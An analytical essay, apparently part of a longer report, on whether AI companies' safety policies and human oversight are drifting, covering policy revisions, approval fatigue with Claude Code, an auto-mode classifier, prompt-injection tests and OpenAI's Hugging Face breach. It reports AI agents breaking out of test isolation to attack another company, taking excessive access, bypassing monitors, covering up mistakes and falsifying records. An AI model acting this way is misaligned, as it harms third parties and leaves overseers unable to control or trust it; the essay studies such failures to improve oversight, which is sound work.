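On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it could not determine whether the rate had doubled.

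Five days later, Anthropic reported in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the decision reflected expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself, and Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

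Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold when its own released model did not yet clearly qualify. This counts against the most suspicious reading of the July revision, that Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid ever crossing it.

The more important change is in what Anthropic must do after a model reaches a capability threshold. The 2025 policy required it to upgrade its safeguards. Now it must obtain at least one full external review if it withholds important information from its public risk report, and it must delay the model if either of the two situations involving competitors applies. It lists stronger protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot guarantee them alone.

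An external review is still useful, but the public can check only part of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had given METR sensitive internal data and complete independence in reaching its conclusions. He also acknowledged in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company "redacted a lot", partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid showing other developers how to go faster.

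### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also raised the risk rating it gave its models, from "very low" with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 to "low" with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An organization that had stopped noticing danger would be unlikely to admit to more risk.

These ratings summarise expert judgement, because nobody can measure the risk directly. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, on claims that various failures are "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "likely to be mitigated". One supporting claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This is reasonable evidence, but such evidence accumulates whenever nothing visibly goes wrong. Anthropic also cites alignment tests, monitoring and experiments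 with deliberately adversarial training.

Some of the relevant evidence is numerical, but nobody has published a formula for converting the numbers into "low" or "very low". For example, the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated, when it released Opus 5.5, that AI research was going at least 1.5 times as fast.

No release rule depended on the difference either. The policy in force since July 2026 has no scale of ratings and no rating at which Anthropic must stop. Anthropic must analyse the risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and get approval from its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The rating could rise again with the next model, and the same two people could approve that model too. To detect drift, an outsider would have to ask in advance which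 rating would be too high.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level and GPT-6 Astra

Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, the company could keep developing a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to "high" or below, and could release it only if they brought the risk down to "medium" or below. In 2025 OpenAI stopped scoring the risk that remained after safeguards and instead judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. Models at the High level needed sufficient safeguards before release, and models at Critical, the highest level, also needed them during development. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be.

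OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the revision brought "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. The safeguards may be stronger, but the old version gave outsiders a level that the remaining risk must not exceed, while the new one depends more on OpenAI's judgement of its own precautions. The Decoder reports that an internal advisory group assesses the safeguards, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

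GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organizations. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI said it would give the full capabilities only to a small group of testers.

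OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act, which is the right response to an early warning. The managers of Columbia's last mission did not. But the first release came only 27 days after that announcement. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether it had adequate safeguards for every kind of work that continued in those weeks, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were adequate.

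### When a competitor sets the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. It is often a sensible measure. For example, stopping a chatbot from repeating a recipe found in any school textbook does little good. But the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and developers increasingly choose each other's models.

Williams and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of 13 organizations in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to the risk of their models relative to competitors'. The wording varies:

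- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model with weaker ones. It must say so publicly, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must remain more protective than that developer.
- Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that line in September, but kept a provision for lower security if other public models had similar abilities and weaker protection.
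- Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model".
- Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon makes a similar comparison with public research and existing tools.

Under Meta's test, if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would count as critical, because each company could say that the harm would have been possible without its own model.

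Before a company can safely use such a clause, it has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as it seems, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add meaningfully to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Developers struggle to assess even their own models, and they don't publish all their safeguards.

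The argument that the damage is already done is also weaker for some harms than for others. A terrorist may gain little from a second unprotected model if he knows about the first and can easily switch to it. But accidents increase with the number of users, so a second careless company exposes more people. For loss of control, the risks could add up or even compound. If each unsafe model independently had a 1 percent chance of causing loss of control, two would together have almost a 2 percent chance, and six almost 6 percent.

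Here the reference point moves when another company acts, whereas in the cases described earlier a company compared its performance with its own recent past. If each of six developers may accept 5 percent more risk than the riskiest comparable model poses, and each does so twice, one after another, the accepted risk rises by about 80 percent (1.05¹² ≈ 1.8), even though no single step exceeds 5 percent. Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which a single careless company prompts all the others to lower their standards at once.

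OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the competitor would keep it from taking part in that sequence, but the baseline could still fall if another company kept lowering it. European railways, by contrast, use a comparison that prevents standards from falling. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new transport system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

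In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when they cost no more. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify a decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant. These conditions make it harder for total risk to rise unacknowledged, but they don't set a limit on it.

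### Learning or drift

Emilio Barkett of Columbia University and three co-authors have made the most direct attempt to apply Vaughan's theory to AI companies. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare these companies with the organizations behind Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They identify four mechanisms:

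- Production pressure: competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle, and people who urge caution have to prove their case.
- False assurance from prior success: developers treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable system is safe.
- Structural secrecy: safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information, so warnings may not reach the people who decide on a release.
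- Erosion of independent oversight: the companies write, carry out and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them.

The parallels are reasonable, but most of the evidence shows conditions that favor drift, not that drift has happened. "Erosion" also seems the wrong word for the last mechanism, because AI companies have never had an established system of oversight to weaken, as the FAA did. Barkett and colleagues overstate the findings of the review by Sedlar and colleagues when they say it found consistent evidence in every industry.

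Barkett and colleagues admit the main weakness in their argument, which is that departures by safety researchers and revisions of safety policies fit both normalization of deviance and organizations "learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They also concede that AI developers talk about these dangers far more than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear industry did.

One proposed way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting is to examine what prompts their policy revisions and how the policies change. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, and the language should become more permissive.

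This test gives its clearest result for the February 2026 rewrite, in which Anthropic seems to have dropped its pause commitment more because of competition than because of evidence that pausing was unnecessary. Its published explanation relies heavily on what competitors might do, and Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also said that its safety tests had become inconclusive, but no longer being able to show that a model is safe is a poor reason to relax the rule.

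However, the test does not establish normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. NASA's engineers came to see the damage as acceptable, whereas Anthropic deliberately changed its policy, wisely or not. It announced that it was giving up a commitment, explained why, and still described what it thought the whole industry should do. The danger of normalization may come later, when new employees and reviewers treat the 2026 version as the original standard.

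OpenAI's clause about competitors also fits the competitive explanation moderately well, because it appeared two months after four other companies had published frameworks with similar comparisons. OpenAI may have been copying them, or all five companies may have noticed the same problem. OpenAI also made its framework more permissive by removing persuasion, although there had been no obvious discovery that persuasion was safe.

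The other revisions are harder to classify. In October 2024 Anthropic responded to its own experience, which looks like learning, but it did so by relaxing the rule it had just broken. In May 2025 it narrowed a security requirement eight days before announcing that it had put the protections into effect. Barkett and colleagues test for competitive events and could miss this one, since a company's own launch can create as much pressure as a competitor's. The 2026 changes to the research threshold followed discussions about its wording as well as growing evidence of acceleration. Giving Anthropic's trust more power made the policy stricter, with no obvious competitive motive.

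AI news is so frequent that a revision can closely follow a competitor's release by coincidence. If competitors released important models at random, once a month on average, the chance that at least one release fell in the month before any given revision would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have made nine revisions between them. At that release rate, there would be a 10 percent chance that at least eight of the nine followed a competitor's release within a month, even if competition had no influence. Safety incidents are also now common enough that a revision can follow one by chance and wrongly appear to be a response to it.

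One event can also belong to both categories. For example, a competitor's powerful new model creates pressure to catch up and provides new information about what AI can do. Researchers could improve the test by deciding beforehand which events count and by classifying each change as stricter or looser without seeing its date, but they would still have only nine revisions by two companies.

### Stricter in practice than on paper

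The events of August to November 2026 are the best evidence that written limits on AI risk have not simply weakened over time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the company's new caution to Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August. In late September, after further incidents, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, covering training, testing and other work in which they used tools.

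That month Reuters also reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI treated this as a reason not to release the model, as NASA should have treated the foam lost in October 2002. It did not dismiss the behaviour as a familiar quirk or rely on earlier models having been released with few disasters. By the test of Barkett and colleagues, these decisions clearly count as learning, because they followed safety information and went against OpenAI's commercial interest.

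Anthropic provides a different kind of counter-evidence. In an essay on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that this delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

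Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a significant delay in an industry where, by his account, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It also came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had also met one of its published safety goals almost three months early. By 6 October, it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, which it had aimed to finish by 1 January 2027.

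Anthropic weakened its written promises in February. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it later did so. Its behaviour in November was stricter than its promises clearly required. The reverse happened with NASA's foam problem, where the written requirement stayed strict while practice became laxer.

A voluntary pause protects people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts, but Anthropic's executives can end it or decide against the next one without breaking a commitment that outsiders could point to. Under the old policy, Anthropic could not have resumed without adequate safeguards unless it openly breached the policy or publicly revised it.

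### No public limit on loss of control

No public body appears to have set a measurable limit for loss of human control over AI. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to assess loss of control as one of several serious risks and to define measurable levels at which they would consider a risk unacceptable, but the Code leaves the choice of levels to them.

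It is also unclear whether a company could set its level by looking at its competitors. Williams and colleagues think the Code lets companies compare their security with that of openly available models, but they are less sure it allows this for other safeguards.

The companies' own limits for loss of control mostly describe an argument that developers should make. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. It sets no maximum acceptable probability, and it says that early on, while the danger is only plausible, the argument can rest largely on the systems' limited abilities.

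Amodei has proposed a law under which regulators could block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable. That would take the final decision away from the developer. Someone would still have to define "unacceptable" early on, because regulators could grow used to the risks they approve.

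## How human checks on AI relax in daily use

A written limit on AI can stay the same while the people who apply it check less and less. This is easiest to see in AI agents, which carry out tasks through actions such as editing files or running commands. Many agents ask a person for permission before they act. A company can keep a rule for years that a person must approve every action, however carefully that person checks each request.

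### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software for programmers. Under its original settings, it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic did not give a sample or period for either figure, so the increase may not be a real trend.

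A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of requests, and a reviewer who approves without reading approves 100 percent. Telling them apart requires seeing what each does with a dangerous request.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

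This decline is consistent with people checking less carefully after many uneventful requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no projects of their own to lose.

Users can also turn off approval requests. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise agents, based on millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Blockchain News reports that new users chose full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience chose it in more than 40 percent.

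According to the Greek Courier's partial reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the sample was interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic thought the gradual rise suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", but noted that some users may just have been changing the default settings to suit themselves. People who use a tool 750 times presumably like it, so they may have been more trusting than average from the start.

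Even users who still received approval requests had often switched off the important ones. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules with much the same effect. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these users had technically never turned off manual approval.

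### Justified trust or nominal checking

Some of the evidence suggests that experienced users have learned to supervise better. New users interrupt Claude in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent, where a turn is roughly the work Claude does between one instruction and the next. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but 3 percent of individual requests. Someone who reads the plan carefully and then lets the agent work may supervise it better than someone who clicks through 100 routine commands.

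However, the interruption figures don't show whether people are stopping dangerous actions or just changing their minds about the work. Users who have turned off permission requests can intervene only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if those users paid less attention. Approving a plan also doesn't help if the agent departs from it. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Someone who had approved the task would have had no reason to expect that.

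Both readings are most likely right, but about different checks. People still examine plans, but many users now check individual actions in name only.

Anthropic responded by replacing that check with an automated classifier that reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. On 14 August the company began making this "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed.

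Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic sells the product and reported all these results in support of it.

Even so, a check that catches 89 percent of dangerous commands is much better than one that catches 14 percent. The problem is that Anthropic judged auto mode against human review that had already become lax. It asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" compared with careful review of every action. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond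 its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, but its own data suggest that many are out of the habit.

### "It worked last time"

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to this kind of trust. He argued that AI companies treat language models' output as reliable although they know it isn't. Models don't consistently follow instructions, and an attacker can make them less reliable by hiding instructions in a web page or file they read (prompt injection). Yet companies increasingly let this output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax their guard or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". In his view, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

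In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recommended Rehberger's essay of the same name. He had long worried about whether anybody would care about prompt injection before it caused a headline-grabbing loss. Willison uses Vaughan's term in its popular sense, but Rehberger's argument also applies when nobody breaks a rule, such as when a company follows its own procedures and draws the wrong conclusion from a quiet year.

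A year without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than a run of safe flights was for the shuttle, because attackers choose when to strike. The shuttle calculation assumed that every flight had the same chance of disaster. An attacker may wait until agents have access to something worth stealing, so a million uneventful sessions may mean only that nobody has tried very hard to attack.

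Deliberate attacks are a better test. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate for Anthropic's models would be about 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts were independent, but they were repetitions of 72 scenarios, so a bound of about 4 percent is more cautious. The attackers had also designed the scenarios against an older Claude model, whereas real attackers could adapt to the new ones. Despite these limits, the test provides the kind of evidence that Rehberger thought companies were proceeding without.

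### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, without unrestricted internet access, but many communicated through an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

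OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this behaviour for weeks. The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | How they handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team observed it, but leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | A network alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
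| 5 July | An outage, with signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Responders treated it as a security incident, revoked the agents' access and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff investigated, stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

By 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

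Staff handled the June and July warnings mainly as computer security problems. That was partly reasonable, and they made real repairs, but it led them to focus on the damaged service rather than the agents' behaviour, much as NASA's maintenance label led people to focus on the damaged tiles rather than the foam. OpenAI later acknowledged that such agent behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

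The case also resembles Vaughan's account of structural secrecy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that neither the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident. Yet the on-call responders had traced the June alert to the board about a week earlier, and several researchers told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. Nobody appears to have hidden this information, but the people who had it were mostly on different teams from those who could have acted on it.

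It is less clear that OpenAI had normalized the behaviour. The on-call staff may have given their advice in June because they saw the message board as a familiar quirk, but OpenAI has not published their reasoning. There is no equivalent of the March 1984 briefing in which NASA's engineers called erosion acceptable. The warnings also arrived over about six weeks, a short time for a new standard to become established. On the available evidence, poor communication and a missing category explain more than normalization does.

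Outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings, because METR's investigation excluded the company's response process and almost everything known about it comes from OpenAI. The company admits that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

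OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the default was to continue the test unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning exactly what to look for.

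In the METR investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. The investigators could not always check the agents' work, and they could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

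METR was open about its reliance on AI, without which it could not have covered the material in the time available. But it depended partly on the kind of system it was investigating, much as NASA's reviewers depended on engineers for their facts. If future investigations involve more material, overseers will probably depend on AI more.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

In September 2026 Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. The sources said most were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. OpenAI had disclosed six cases of concerning behaviour in the preceding weeks, including models that covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission.

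The total is hard to interpret because it comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has published how an incident was defined or how many sessions were searched. A larger count could also be a sign of better oversight, since a company that looks harder will find more incidents.

But a long list can also make each item look ordinary. If a company spent an hour on each of 20,000 episodes, the review would take about 11 people a full year, so the company would have to sort most episodes quickly or automatically. Reviewers would naturally start with those that caused harm and might close the rest as variations on something they had seen before. NASA had a similar problem with its 3,233 waivers, none of which stood out. There is no evidence yet that OpenAI or Anthropic has sorted its episodes this way.

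### A safety lead's criticism

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major model releases and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing a safety approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He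 wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, but as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri added that the company was strengthening the security of its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. The training pauses and the cancelled release described earlier support part of this reply, but they don't address Robinson's complaint that the company discovers problems by having them.

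People who have worked at OpenAI disagreed about his argument, in comments that the blogger thezvi collected. An employee who writes as roon called iterative deployment a massive success because, if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through that process. Miles Brundage, a former employee, regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thought companies should learn from experience, but he objected to releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up shipping but not learning.

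Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He said practices that had worked a year earlier, for the models of 2025, could no longer prevent serious incidents. If he is right, a company can fall short even if its tests, staffing and procedures stay the same, because the systems they are supposed to contain become more powerful. NASA's engineers did not have this problem, because the shuttle's boosters did not become more capable between flights.

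Robinson had an unusually good view of OpenAI's safety work, but the published extracts mostly describe attitudes. They don't identify a standard that people stopped enforcing, so they are better evidence that the culture is too optimistic than that it has drifted. He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone.

### Known precautions that nobody took

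The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", which society can manage much as it managed earlier ones. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they interpret the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of security and organization. They say that known methods of AI control, meaning restrictions that contain an agent even if it misbehaves, would have prevented the breach, but OpenAI had not applied them adequately. They expect control to get harder as agents improve, so they want more research on it and organizational changes that make companies use existing methods.

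They admit to three mistakes in their earlier work. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing models, and they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also gave too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

Their reading fits the evidence about OpenAI better than a strict version of normalization of deviance does, because a company can't drift away from a precaution it never adopted. But both explanations can apply at once, since a company that has gone a long time without a serious breach has little reason to spend money on controls.

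Kapoor and Narayanan also find some reassurance in the incidents. They had predicted that AI's dangers would emerge gradually, and they point out that agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce. In the shuttle programme, by contrast, the early warnings stayed mostly inside NASA and its contractors. METR's findings partly support Kapoor and Narayanan. About 7 percent of the records it examined contained entries that agents had falsified, but these were small experiments and easy to spot. Investigators may not be able to count on that with more capable agents.

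### When "a person reviewed it" stays true

Governments also use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa or parole, and they often promise that a person will have the final say. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on this promise. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. They often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they don't reliably improve the decision. Green thought the policies could therefore do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting agencies blame the person who had the final say.

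In an early example, Polish job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the campaign group Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Their reasons for accepting the result included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Poland later abandoned the system.

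More recent cases show the same weaknesses. In 2023 ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International published documents about a tool that recommends actions in British immigration cases. Officials could overrule the tool, but they had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation and did not have to explain why they accepted one.

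None of these cases covers the same office over several years, so they show weak review but not necessarily drift. Review could weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose an agency requires an official to review every decision its software recommends, and each official works eight hours a day.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that an official reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% |
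| Cases per official per day | 40 | 120 | 480 |
| Time per case | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Who can overrule the software | The official | The official, with written reasons | Only a supervisor |
| Recommendations overruled | 8% | 3% | 0.5% |

If the software is wrong in 10 percent of cases throughout, and officials overrule it only when it is wrong, the share of wrong decisions rises from 2 percent to 9.5 percent. In the earlier example, the company's staff checked a smaller share of decisions each year, and that decline could at least set off an alarm. Here the share checked stays at 100 percent, and the agency can truthfully tell a court or a parliament that a person reviewed every case.

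The low rate of overruling does not prove there is a problem, because the software may have improved. If its error rate had fallen to 2.5 percent by year 5, officials who overruled 0.5 percent of recommendations would leave 2 percent of decisions wrong, the same as in year 1. The agency's records would look the same whether the software had improved or the officials' checks had weakened. To find out which had happened, someone would have to decide a sample of cases again without seeing the recommendations, or plant some wrong recommendations among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

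Courts don't always accept that a person made a decision just because that person formally had the final say. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally makes the final choice. The ruling shifts attention to how much influence the person really has, which is much harder to measure than whether somebody signed the form.

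### Drift without an accident

After the Challenger and Columbia accidents, investigators found the causes by recovering wreckage, reading memos and asking people under public pressure why they had accepted the damage. Until then, most people outside the shuttle programme did not know that NASA's standards had slipped. The Hugging Face breach had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because without it the public might never have heard about the message boards.

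A gradual loss of human control might never produce such an event. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over society even if no AI system ever rebels or escapes. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives people influence even where they have no vote.

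If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them. Competition puts any company or country that holds back at a disadvantage. Losses in one area can also spread to others, for instance if businesses that depend little on human workers use their wealth to influence laws. Each replacement can make sense for the people who make it, and many will bring benefits.

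This argument is theoretical and could be wrong. Voters might notice falling wages or unresponsive governments and demand changes while they still have the power to get them. People might keep control through ownership and law, and AI might help them supervise institutions they understand poorly. Nobody has measured human influence over a whole society well enough to settle the question.

The connection with normalization of deviance is an inference, but a fairly direct one. Each step would look like a successful delegation, which would be a reason to take the next one. Programmers who let agents run unattended and officials who approve a case a minute show that people can stop exercising a check they still formally have, without anything dramatic happening, but they are not evidence that society is losing control.

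Kapoor and Narayanan's reassurance depends on agents visibly misbehaving, so it would not apply to a gradual loss of influence, in which the systems might do exactly what their owners asked. Fixing the visible incidents could even make this slower problem easier to miss, if people took a falling number of breaches as proof that they were still in charge.

Investigators would also have little to compare the result with. The Presidential Commission could find in the records that engineers had originally expected no erosion of the shuttle's O-rings, but no comparable document states how much influence people should keep over their economy or government. NASA could ground the shuttle as soon as it understood the danger, but a society that discovered late how many decisions it had delegated to AI might no longer be able to reclaim them.

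## Safeguards proposed for bodies that oversee AI

People who oversee AI can record a limit, its date and the reasons for it before any company has a model that is about to cross it. Later investigators can then compare any changes to the limit with that record.

### Limits with a fixed starting point

A limit is harder to loosen unnoticed if its reference point is fixed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of 12 companies, quotes an example from OpenAI. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the "tools available in 2021". Google DeepMind's threshold for such weapons also uses a baseline without generative AI. Testers therefore compare every new model with the same baseline rather than with the previous model.

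A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. Testers need a comparison group that works without modern AI, but even without it, a student who learned biology from a chatbot is not quite comparable to a novice in 2021. A company could reasonably ask for a later baseline, but testers would then no longer count the help that models had added since 2021.

All 12 companies had said how they would update their policies, but only nine had set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

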